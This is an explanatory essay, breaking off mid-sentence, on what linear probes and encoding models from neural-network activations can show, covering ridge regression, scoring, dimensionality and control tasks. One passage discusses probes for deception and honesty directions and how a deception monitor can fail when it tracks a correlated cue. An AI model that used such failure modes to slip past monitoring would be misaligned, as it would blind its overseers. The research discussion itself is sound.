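# What linear mappings from network activations can show about shared concepts

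## Activations, target variables and the linear maps between them

In the study of neural networks, a linear mapping uses a weighted sum of a network's activations to predict something outside the network, such as a word's part of speech, a statement's truth or the response of a patch of human cortex to a sentence. Researchers fit the weights to data. If the mapping also predicts well on new data, they often conclude that the network represents the thing predicted, and some also conclude that it does so as people do. The method began in neuroscience, where researchers in the early 2000s trained classifiers to tell from a brain scan what a person was looking at. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, trace its arrival in machine learning to several groups working around 2016.

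An artificial network passes an input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number for a given input, typically by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer and applying a simple nonlinear function. These numbers are called activations, and the activations of one layer form a vector. GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model often used in research on predicting brain activity, has 48 layers with vectors of 1,600 numbers each, so a single short word produces 48 such vectors.

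The target variable is whatever the map should predict, and its exact definition can decide the result. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear maps from its activations told black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the maps instead predicted whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy in the same network reached 99% at the fourth layer.

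### Probes and encoding models

A probe predicts a label from a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the general form. For a trained network $f$, $f_l(x)$ denotes the activations at layer $l$ on input $x$. A separate model $g$, the probe, learns to predict a property $z$, such as whether a word is a noun, from $f_l(x)$. The network $f$ stays fixed while $g$ trains.

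Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system, because probes measure the network without changing it. Their probe computes one weighted sum per class and converts the sums to probabilities. They attached these probes along the depth of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and used each to predict the object in the picture. The error rate was 99% at the raw image, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, and it fell almost continuously in between.

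An encoding model predicts brain responses from a network's activations. Researchers record people's brain activity while they read, hear or watch a set of stimuli, run the network on the same stimuli, and fit a linear map from its activations to the recordings. Two kinds of recording matter most here. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and locates activity well, but a whole-brain scan takes one to four seconds (Oota, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment*). Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes that surgeons place directly on the surface of the brain. It follows activity fast enough to separate one word from the next, but only in patients who have these electrodes and only where the electrodes are placed.

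The resulting datasets are much larger in one dimension than the other. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) re-analyses data from an fMRI experiment with 384 sentences and 12,155 voxels, and also uses an ECoG dataset with 416 words and 97 electrodes. Researchers usually fit a separate map for each voxel or electrode. With fMRI, they must also allow for the slow response of blood flow. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) does this by including several copies of each feature in the regression, delayed by up to eight seconds, and fitting a separate weight for each copy.

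### Fitting the weights

The most common way to fit such a map is ridge regression. Write $h_i$ for the activation vector that stimulus $i$ produces and $y_i$ for the target variable on that stimulus. Ridge regression picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(y_i - b - w^\top h_i\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The left-hand term is the sum of squared prediction errors, and the right-hand term penalizes large weights, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ the formula is ordinary least squares; as $\lambda$ grows, the weights shrink toward zero. This worsens the fit to the training stimuli but often improves predictions for new stimuli, because a map with many free weights can fit noise.

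A toy example with a two-unit network, four training words, one voxel and $\lambda = 1$ shows the arithmetic. The fitting does not use the last three words.

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Measured response | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog (training) | 1 | 1 | 9 | 7.8 |
| cat (training) | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5.4 |
| hammer (training) | −1 | 1 | 4 | 4.6 |
| saw (training) | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2.2 |
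| horse (test) | 1 | 0 | 7 | 6.6 |
| spade (test) | −1 | 0 | 3 | 3.4 |
| violin (test) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6.2 |

The training responses average 5, so $b = 5$, and the deviations from that average are 4, 0, −1 and −3. For each unit, multiply its activations by these deviations and add up: unit 1 gives 4 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 8, and unit 2 gives 4 − 0 − 1 + 3 = 6. Then divide by the sum of the unit's squared activations plus $\lambda$, which is 4 + 1 = 5 for both. The weights are 1.6 and 1.2. (Without the penalty they would be 2 and 1.5. The shortcut of treating each unit separately works only because the two units are uncorrelated over the training words; in general one has to solve for all the weights jointly, with $w = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top y$, where the rows of $H$ are the activation vectors and both activations and targets have had their means subtracted.)

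We can fit a probe to the same activations by replacing the voxel's response with a label, +1 for animals and −1 for tools. The same steps then give weights of 0.8 and 0. The probe classifies horse (0.8) and spade (−0.8) correctly, and scores violin at exactly 0, on the boundary between the two categories. Most probes use a loss function designed for categories, but the map is still a weighted sum of the activations.

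### Scoring the predictions

A map's score on its training stimuli is almost useless for judging it, because the weights were chosen to make that score good. Researchers therefore hold out some stimuli for testing. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* describes a typical procedure for fMRI responses to 165 sounds. For each of ten random splits, the researchers fitted the map on 83 sounds and tested it on the other 82. They chose $\lambda$ separately for each voxel by trying 81 values on the training sounds alone, so that the test sounds could not influence the choice.

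The conclusions that a good score supports depend on how much the test stimuli differ from the training stimuli. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) give the example of a linear classifier that separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. If the test uses new recordings of responses to the same pictures, the classifier should succeed even on signals from the retina, where any two pictures produce different patterns. Only a test on different cats and dogs gives evidence about whether the brain region separates the categories.

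Two scores are in common use for encoding models. Pearson correlation measures how closely predictions and measurements rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. Out-of-sample $R^2$ compares the map's squared error with that of a trivial rival which always guesses the training mean:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{map}}}{E_{\text{mean}}},$$

where $E_{\text{map}}$ adds up the map's squared errors on the test stimuli and $E_{\text{mean}}$ adds up the rival's. A value of 0 means the map does no better than the constant guess, and a negative value means it does worse. In the toy case the squared errors on the three test words are 0.16, 0.16 and 1.44, which add up to 1.76. Guessing 5 every time gives 4 + 4 + 0 = 8. So $R^2$ is 1 − 1.76/8 = 0.78, and the correlation works out at 0.92.

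These two numbers can differ greatly. Suppose scanner drift had lowered all three test responses by two points, to 5, 1 and 3. The correlation would still be 0.92, because it is unaffected by a constant offset or rescaling, but $R^2$ would drop to 0.07. Studies that report only the correlation are therefore not directly comparable with studies that report only $R^2$.

On brain data, even a perfect model would score below 1 on both measures, because a voxel's response to the same sentence varies between presentations and a model that gives the same prediction each time cannot account for that variation. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given this variability. Researchers usually estimate it by repeating stimuli and measuring how consistent the responses are, for example by correlating one half of the repetitions with the other. Kazemian (2025), in *Model-Brain Mapping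 Methods*, a Stanford lecture, points out that a model that explains 20% of the variance may look poor but be as good as the data allow. If only 20% of a voxel's variance is repeatable, a perfect model would have an $R^2$ of about 0.2 and a correlation of about 0.45 (the square root of 0.2).

Many studies divide the raw score by the ceiling. *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard, 2023) describes the Brain Score metric as the correlation on held-out data divided by the estimated ceiling and averaged over voxels and participants. A raw correlation of 0.30 under a ceiling of 0.45 becomes 0.67. This makes noisy and clean recordings easier to compare, but any error in the estimated ceiling also changes the normalized score. How well an encoding model predicts held-out responses is generally called neural predictivity. Researchers also use the term "alignment" between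 models and brains, which is unrelated to whether an AI system's goals are safe.

### Why researchers restrict themselves to linear maps

With enough data, a more flexible map would usually predict better, so restricting maps to weighted sums needs a justification, which comes partly from information theory. In a simple chain of layers, each layer computes its activations from the layer before, so it cannot contain information about the input that the earlier layer lacked. An unlimited map could in principle find a lion in a photograph from the raw pixels just as well as from the last layer. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina": a powerful enough decoder could name objects from retinal signals, yet the retina does not recognise objects. Depth improves the format of the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion beside a printout of the image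 file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the picture would help a person recognise the lion in time. A map of low expressiveness, meaning one that can fit only a narrow range of relations, leaves most of the processing to the network, so its success is better evidence about the network.

A downstream unit can compute a weighted sum, so if a linear map can recover a property from a layer, a single unit in the next layer could recover it too, given suitable connections. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that neuroscientists sometimes call such information "explicit" for this reason.

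Researchers also have a practical reason to use linear maps when making comparisons. Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, consider a researcher who wants to know whether an early or a late layer of a vision network better predicts a region of visual cortex. A flexible map could transform the early layer's features into the late layer's, and the two layers would then predict the region equally well.

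The same paper gives reasons to doubt that these arguments justify linear maps in general. The readout argument applies only to maps from the system under study to a property, such as probes, and not to encoding models, which map in the opposite direction. Real neurons probably read from few inputs and in nonlinear ways. A linear map can also be too permissive as well as too strict. For example, voxel-level biases in fMRI signals from the primary visual cortex let a linear decoder recover the orientation of a line, although those biases are distinct from the orientation-specific columns of neurons that do the relevant computation. The paper favours measuring the complexity of a map over classifying maps as linear or nonlinear. That seems right in principle, but most of the published evidence comes from linear maps, so most of the dispute is about them.

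In interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside AI systems, researchers also justify the practice with the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The strong form, that all features are directions, is almost certainly false for language models, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes. For instance, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, has many supporting examples, but Lee and colleagues object that a claim about "some features" is hard to refute and that evidence for one feature in one model does not carry over to another.

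### Readable, used, shared

Researchers cite a good score in support of three claims. The weakest is that the information can be read out, meaning that some weighted sum of the activations predicts the target variable on new stimuli. A held-out score well above suitable baselines comes close to showing this directly for the stimuli tested.

A stronger claim is that the network uses the information. A probe cannot establish this by itself, because it is trained after the network and its training has no connection with the network's output. Belinkov observes that early work largely assumed that the network used the information. A property may be present in the activations as a by-product of something else and have no effect on what the network does next. Testing for an effect requires changing the activations and observing the output. Even then, the probe's weight vector need not be the right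 direction in which to change them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that a direction for reading a property from the activations is a different mathematical object from a direction for changing them. When the activations are re-expressed in new coordinates through an invertible matrix $A$, a displacement $v$ becomes $Av$, while a vector of probe weights $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$. The two are easy to confuse because both are stored as lists of 1,600 numbers.

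The most ambitious claim is that two systems share a concept, such as a network and a brain, or a network and the people who wrote the labels. Karamolegkou and colleagues surveyed linear maps because they take them to measure structural similarity, and they found the evidence from about 30 studies ambiguous. One of their examples shows that a map could reach a typical score by capturing only word length. In a popular test, the map is used to match two words to two brain recordings, and guessing is right 50% of the time. If the recordings reflect only whether a word is long or short, and the map captures this perfectly, it will be right on every pair that mixes a long word with a short one, which is about half of all pairs, and right half the time on the rest. Its accuracy would be 75%, and published results tend to lie between 70 and 80%. Such a score therefore can't show whether the network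 and the brain share word meanings or only a sensitivity to word length. Philosophers also set further conditions on what counts as representing a concept, which scores of this kind don't test.

Whether concepts are shared matters to people who hope to find human concepts inside AI systems. Researchers have reported linear directions for geographical location and historical time, and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a "truth direction" that separates true from false statements across varied topics. Lee and colleagues also list honesty, deception, sycophancy and political perspective. Someone who wants to monitor a model for deception needs the deception direction to track what people mean by the word, including in situations unlike the examples used to find it. If it tracks something that only accompanied deception in those examples, such as a tone of voice or a type of story, the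 probe will score well in testing but fail when that feature and deception don't occur together.

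## Why high-dimensional activations are easy to fit

A layer of GPT2-XL produces 1,600 activations for each sentence. The fMRI dataset that Hadidi and colleagues re-analysed has 384 sentences, so a linear map from this layer has about four weights per sentence. With more weights than sentences, the map can fit the training data exactly, whatever the network has learned and even if the target variable is random. How well the map predicts the target variable for new sentences depends partly on how evenly the activations spread over their 1,600 dimensions, and networks can differ in this for reasons unrelated to the target variable.

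### Counting the labellings a linear map can fit

In the earlier toy example, the two-unit activations of dog (1, 1), cat (1, −1), hammer (−1, 1) and saw (−1, −1) sit at the corners of a square. A linear classifier is a straight line with a different label on each side. Four words have 2⁴ = 16 possible two-way labellings, and a line can produce 14 of them. It can leave all four words on the same side (2 labellings), cut off a single word (8), or separate two neighbouring corners from the other two (4). The remaining two labellings put dog and saw on one side and cat and hammer on the other, which no line can do because each pair occupies opposite corners.

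Thomas Cover published the general rule, the function-counting theorem, in 1965. For $P$ points in $N$ dimensions, the number of labellings that a weighted sum plus a constant can produce is

$$C(P, N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N} \binom{P-1}{k}.$$

The points must be in general position, which rules out accidental alignments such as three points on one line in a plane. For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. A third unit would add 1 to the sum in parentheses, bringing the total to 16. Once $N$ reaches $P - 1$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and the formula gives $2^P$, so a linear classifier can produce every labelling.

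With 384 sentences and 1,600 dimensions, $N$ is far above that threshold. The sentences have about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ possible labellings, and a linear probe can fit any of them if the activations are in general position. It would get 100% on a label for sentences about animals, and also on a label for sentences whose position in the list is a prime number. The theorem also shows that enough data removes this freedom. At 3,202 sentences, twice the number of weights including the constant, a linear probe can fit exactly half of all labellings. The share falls sharply around this point, from nearly all labellings at 2,800 sentences to almost none at 4,000.

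When the weights outnumber the stimuli, least squares without a penalty can reproduce any list of 384 numbers, including a voxel's responses in their original or shuffled order.

### What held-out testing fixes

If someone labels the 384 sentences by flipping a coin and fits a probe to 300 of them, the probe will get all 300 right but only about half of the remaining 84, which is chance. Held-out testing therefore shows when a map has only memorised its training data. If the training and test data are independent, a high held-out score means that the activations contain some regularity that is shared with the target variable and generalises to new stimuli.

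We can't tell from the score what that regularity is. Many vision studies use recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of monkeys, a late stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. During the recordings, the monkeys looked at objects pasted onto natural scenes. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) compared predictions of these data when the network and the monkeys were shown an object against the same background with predictions when the backgrounds differed. They found that a good proportion of the score came from the backgrounds. Testing on held-out images could not have revealed this, because the new images had backgrounds too.

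Held-out testing is also a weaker check when the same words occur in the training and test text, because a probe can memorise an arbitrary label for each word and reproduce it at test time. Researchers run control tasks for this reason.

Network A may predict a voxel better than network B simply because it gives the regression more varied features to combine, or because the directions in which its activations vary most happen to be useful for predicting that voxel. Testing on new stimuli rules out overfitting as the reason for A's advantage, but it doesn't rule out these explanations. The way ridge regression works explains how they can arise.

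### How ridge regression treats each direction

Principal component analysis describes a cloud of activation vectors by a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the stimuli vary along each. Subtract the mean from the activations, take every stimulus's coordinate along direction $i$, square these coordinates and add them up. The result, $s_i$, is the squared singular value of that direction. Let $u_i$ be the list of coordinates rescaled to unit length. The ridge prediction for the training stimuli is then

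$$\hat{y} = \sum_i \frac{s_i}{s_i + \lambda}\,(u_i^\top y)\,u_i ,$$

where $y$ also has its mean subtracted. Without the fraction, this would be the ordinary least-squares prediction. Ridge regression computes the same component of the target along each direction and keeps only the share $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$ of it. With a penalty of 10, a direction with $s = 100$ keeps 100/110, or 91%, and a direction with $s = 1$ keeps 1/11, or 9%.

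$s$ is a sum over stimuli, so it grows roughly in proportion to their number. The table shows what happens if the researcher collects ten times as many stimuli and leaves the penalty at 10.

| $s$ with the original stimuli | Share kept | Share kept with ten times as many stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 | 9% | 50% |

So regression can learn a target that lies along high-variance directions from few samples, but needs many more for one along low-variance directions. Suppose two properties are both exact weighted sums of the activations, one lying wholly along the direction with $s = 100$ and the other along the direction with $s = 1$. With the original stimuli, the map misses less than 1% of the variance of the first property and 83% of the variance of the second. A researcher who read the scores as degrees of representation would conclude that the network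 represents the first property and barely represents the second, even though both are linearly present in the layer. In practice researchers tune the penalty on the training data, and for noise-free targets like these they would choose a smaller one. But real brain responses are noisy, and lowering the penalty lets in more noise along the same low-variance directions it would help to fit.

Weak directions also make the weights hard to interpret. The same change in weight shifts the predictions ten times as much along the first direction as along the second, so the data barely constrain the second weight. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, use this to explain why some networks predict the responses of visual neurons accurately, yet fail when researchers use them to generate images meant to control those neurons.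 Prediction only requires the weighted sum to be accurate for natural images, but generating an image means moving the activations along the weight vector, including the parts that natural images barely constrain.

### A formula for the held-out error

The shares in the table describe the fit to the training stimuli. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, applied a formula from statistical physics that gives the expected error over the whole stimulus set when the map has seen only $p$ of the stimuli. It has one term for each direction:

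$$E(p) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_i W_i \left(\frac{\kappa}{p\lambda_i + \kappa}\right)^2 .$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along direction $i$ (the penalty $\lambda$ has no subscript), and $W_i$ is the share of the variance in the brain responses that lies along that direction. The factor containing $\gamma$ is the same for all directions, and $\kappa$ acts as an effective penalty. If $p\lambda_i$ replaces $s$ and $\kappa$ replaces the penalty, the expression in brackets is exactly the share of the target that ridge regression fails to keep. A network therefore predicts brain responses well when most of their variance lies along directions in which the network's activations vary strongly.

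This bias remains even when the penalty is zero. If there are more directions than training stimuli, $\kappa$ is still positive, and the equation defining it implies that the kept shares add up to the number of training stimuli. With 384 training sentences and 1,600 directions, the shares average 24% and are largest for high-variance directions.

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 516 layers from 32 vision networks, using recordings from four visual areas. V1 and V2, at the start of the cortical pathway, were recorded with 135 images of textures, and V4 and IT, further along, with 3,200 images of objects. The team trained on 60% of the images with a penalty of 10⁻¹⁴, which is practically zero. The predicted errors closely matched the measured ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for V4 and IT and 0.90 for V1 and V2.

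The formula helps explain why one layer predicts better than another, because it can give the error of a hypothetical layer that combines the variances $\lambda_i$ of one real layer with the alignments $W_i$ of another. For IT, a network's last layer had lower error than its first mainly because of better alignment. For V1, the variances mattered more, and those of the early layers gave lower error. The same calculation on one network showed that training improved its prediction of IT through alignment, although training also changed the variances considerably.

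Ranking networks by a single score can be misleading. In one network, the layer that predicted IT with the lowest error when the training set was small had the highest error when it was large, so the ranking of layers depended on the amount of data. The spread of variance also depends on the stimuli. Variance was more evenly spread in early layers than in late ones for texture images, and the pattern reversed for object images. However, the theory assumes that a stimulus always produces the same brain response, which isn't true in real recordings.

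### Effective dimensionality and visual cortex

Researchers often summarise the spread of the variances in one number, the effective dimensionality:

$$\mathrm{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Ten directions with equal variance give an effective dimensionality of 10. Two directions with variances of 100 and 1 give 1.02, since nearly all the variance lies along the first. A layer with thousands of units can therefore have a small effective dimensionality, and the number of units by itself is a poor guide to neural predictivity. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) reports a modest correlation (0.46) between the number of features and the V4 score, and no significant correlation for IT.

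Effective dimensionality did much better in Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*. They took 568 layers from 46 convolutional networks, which detect local patterns across an image. Some networks had been trained to classify objects, others had been trained without labels, and others were untrained. They averaged each feature over all positions in the image and measured each layer's effective dimensionality on 10,000 photographs. They fitted linear maps from the layers to recordings at 168 sites in monkey IT, using the 3,200 object images and ten-fold cross-validation.

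Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted IT responses markedly better. This remained true when Elmoznino and Bonner compared only layers with the same depth and number of units, and when they analyzed the untrained, supervised and self-supervised networks separately. Human fMRI responses to 810 objects showed a similar pattern in an object-selective region. The relationship was weaker in most other areas and absent in monkey V1.

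Their explanation is partly about probability. A network whose activations vary along a single direction can explain at most one dimension of the brain's activity, and only if that direction matches one of the brain's. A network that varies along many directions is more likely to have some that overlap with the brain's. Their simulations imply that such networks should tend to predict brain activity better even if the brain's own representation is low-dimensional. They acknowledge that their method can't measure the dimensionality of visual cortex.

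They still regard high dimensionality as a real advantage and give independent evidence for it. In a test with 50 unfamiliar object categories and 50 training images per category, high-dimensional layers were better at classifying new images. Because high dimensionality helps a network learn new categories, it is more than an artefact of the regression. But it could still raise brain scores without the network sharing the brain's features, and the critics build on that possibility.

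### The argument that regression scores measure regression

The most direct attack on judging brain models by linear fit is a position paper by Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024), *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*. They argue that neuroscience has no agreed definition of a good brain model, so researchers adopted neural predictivity as a proxy and then optimised it. They see this as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being informative once people aim for it. They argue that researchers who select networks by how well a linear map fits them mostly rediscover which kinds of features linear regression favours.

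Their main example is the medial entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation. Some of its neurons, called grid cells, fire when the animal reaches any of the points that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. These cells form several modules, each with its own lattice spacing. Nayebi and colleagues trained networks to track position from velocity signals. In 2021, they found that linear maps from these networks accurately predicted recordings from mice, and concluded that the networks were excellent models of the region.

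Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks on the same kind of task. Most learned to track position, but fewer than 10% of those had grid-like units, even by a generous measure. These units appeared only when the researchers trained the network to reproduce a particular artificial pattern of place signals, unlike those of real place cells (neurons that fire at specific locations). The result also depended heavily on the width of that pattern, with 12 cm working well but 11 and 13 cm failing. The networks never developed multiple modules, which are one of the best-established properties of the circuit. The networks that scored so highly in regression came from this same family.

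Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) explain the high scores by effective dimensionality in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. Across the networks in Nayebi's comparison, the score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of effective dimensionality. They cite the same relationship in Elmoznino and Bonner's monkey data and in a study of human hearing. Cueva (2024) supports the general worry with a different kind of evidence. After optimising synthetic data to resemble neural recordings from five experiments on primates, Cueva found that linear regression could give high similarity scores to data that failed to encode variables the animals needed for their task.

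The grid-cell example shows that a network can score high and still lack a central feature of the circuit. It is weaker evidence about why the network scored high, because networks that differ in effective dimensionality also differ in other ways.

### Replies and disputed results

Sorscher and colleagues, who developed the grid-cell networks, responded in 2022. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Sorscher's group argued that an existing theory already explained when grid cells emerge, and that the result was robust for target widths from 11 to 13 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their wider sweep with networks of 4,096 units, the size used in the response, and again found that the grid-like units depended heavily on the width. This exchange is about where grid cells come from and has little effect on the argument about regression.

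The claim about dimensionality has met more contrary evidence. When Canatar and colleagues used all of a layer's activations, effective dimensionality correlated poorly with prediction error in every area they examined. When they averaged each feature over image positions, a fairly strong correlation appeared in IT, but the errors were generally higher, which suggests that averaging discarded information useful for predicting the brain. They think the theory predicts the poor correlation, because effective dimensionality leaves out the alignments $W_i$. Conwell and colleagues likewise found no correlation among trained networks of very different designs.

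Elmoznino and Bonner answer that effective dimensionality is comparable only between similar architectures, because some components, such as normalisation layers, can rescale the variances without changing what the network has learned. They also found the relationship in their own networks without averaging, though it was weaker. This defence is reasonable, but it limits what their result can explain, because researchers often want to compare different architectures. Elmoznino and Bonner also leave open whether the pattern extends to transformers, such as GPT-2, or to language.

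On this evidence, the strong version of the criticism, that linear regression merely rewards rich features, goes too far, because alignment with the brain's responses matters too, often more than the spread of variance. But alignment here means only that the brain's responses vary along the network's main directions for the stimuli tested. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the same theory to support their own position, because none of its terms require the network and the brain to work by a similar mechanism.

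*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap between score and mechanism. The experiment changed the weights of a trained vision network in small steps that left its outputs almost the same, while steering its activations toward better or worse prediction of monkey IT. The network kept its top answer on at least 94% of images, but its score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, a difference of 0.101. Seven different architectures run through the same procedure differed by only 0.074. On images and recording sites not used in the steering, the range shrank to 0.039, so some of the movement was specific to the data used. Predictions of V1, V2 and V4 hardly changed, which would be surprising if the steering had made the activations richer in general.

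Other researchers have tried to define a good model. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model's internal representations should differ from a brain's no more than individual brains differ from one another. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) recommends using the kind of map that relates one animal's responses to another's, and fitting it both from model to brain and from brain to model. The brain-to-model fit helps detect when a network has many directions that the brain lacks, because brain responses will predict that network's activations poorly even if the activations predict brain responses well.

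## Whether the probe found the concept or learned it

A probe may label new sentences correctly because the network represents the concept or because the probe learned the concept in its own training. Suppose a layer preserves only which word the network is reading. A probe with enough free weights can memorize from the labelled examples that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, then tag both correctly in new sentences, even though the layer does not sort words into nouns and verbs. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argued more generally that if the activations preserve the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. They proposed a way to measure how much a given probe can learn this way.

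### Control tasks

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-annotated English sentences with 45 tags. The activations come from the first contextual layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The control task works as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word, with common tags more likely. "Dog" might get the tag for past-tense verbs.
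3. Relabel every occurrence of the word with its arbitrary tag, in the training and test sentences alike, whatever the context.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the arbitrary tags.
5. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which have one or two hidden layers of nonlinear units between the activations and the label.

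| Probe | Real tags (%) | Arbitrary tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the arbitrary ones. This suggests that the small gain on the real tags comes from the larger probe being better at memorising words, rather than from ELMo encoding a little grammatical information nonlinearly. Dropout, a common way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs and units during training, didn't help. It lowered the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4.

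A probe can predict random labels on held-out sentences in the control task because each label is attached to a word, and most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. If the probe can identify a word and remember its label, it will get that word right again. In the earlier coin-flip example, each sentence got its own random label, so accuracy on new sentences fell to chance. The ceiling in the control task is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Every occurrence of a word counts towards accuracy, so memorising a few hundred very common words raises it considerably. To exclude this kind of memorising, a researcher would have to hold out words rather than just sentences.

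Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe tags parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Earlier work had taken such differences in accuracy to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe uses word identity, which is easier to read from the first layer because that layer is closer to the input.

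Low selectivity shows that a probe could have scored well by memorising, but not that it did. The probes for the real and arbitrary tags are trained separately, and the real tags have regularities that their probe may have used instead.

### Why a perfect probe would say nothing about the network

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between finding a property and learning it. They define probing as an attempt to measure the mutual information between a label $T$ and activations $R$:

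$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the activations, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. By the data-processing inequality, no computation can add information about $T$. A network computes $R$ from the sentence $S$, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is plausible for long vectors of real numbers, then some function recovers the sentence from the activations, and the same inequality gives $I(T;S) \le I(T;R)$. Under that assumption, the two quantities are equal.

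If a network gives different sentences different activations, those activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentences do, however little grammar the network has learned. A perfect probe would therefore measure how far English sentences determine the parts of speech of their words, which is a property of English rather than of the network.

The argument also reverses the usual advice to limit a probe's expressiveness. A real probe is imperfect, and its prediction error gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The most accurate probe gives the tightest bound, so researchers should use the best one they can train, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives each word one fixed label, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Choosing probes for high selectivity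 therefore favours those that memorise badly, even though memorising is part of knowing a language.

They prefer to control the activations, by replacing each activation vector with something less informative and measuring how much information the probe loses. (For randomised controls, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) concludes that controlling the labels and controlling the activations are equivalent.) Their experiment compared a multilingual version of the language model BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of the sentence. In English, the uncertainty about the tag was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and 0.23 given BERT's activations, so the context captured by BERT removed a further 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT reduced the uncertainty more than fastText in only five of the eleven languages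 tested. In Turkish it reduced it by 0.13 bits less.

In theory, the Turkish result can't happen. BERT's activations determine the word, and the word determines the fastText vector, so the activations must be at least as informative as the vector. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probes had limited training data and couldn't approximate the functions assumed in the theorem. This seems to me the weak point of their argument against probing, because the theorem describes a perfect probe, while the measured differences come from how hard it is to learn an imperfect one. They largely accept this, writing that BERT may make grammatical information easier to extract and asking future researchers to define "ease of extraction" rigorously. The theorem does show that the mere presence of information in a layer shouldn't be treated as a discovery.

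### Measuring ease of extraction

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer one definition. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. With 45 equally likely tags, a label takes 5.49 bits. If the probe assigns probability 0.99 to the correct tag, it takes about 0.01 bits.

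Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, and the cost of getting one to him has to count too. In the "online" version of the method, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels at full price. Both then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to send the next batch more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the data each time. The total is

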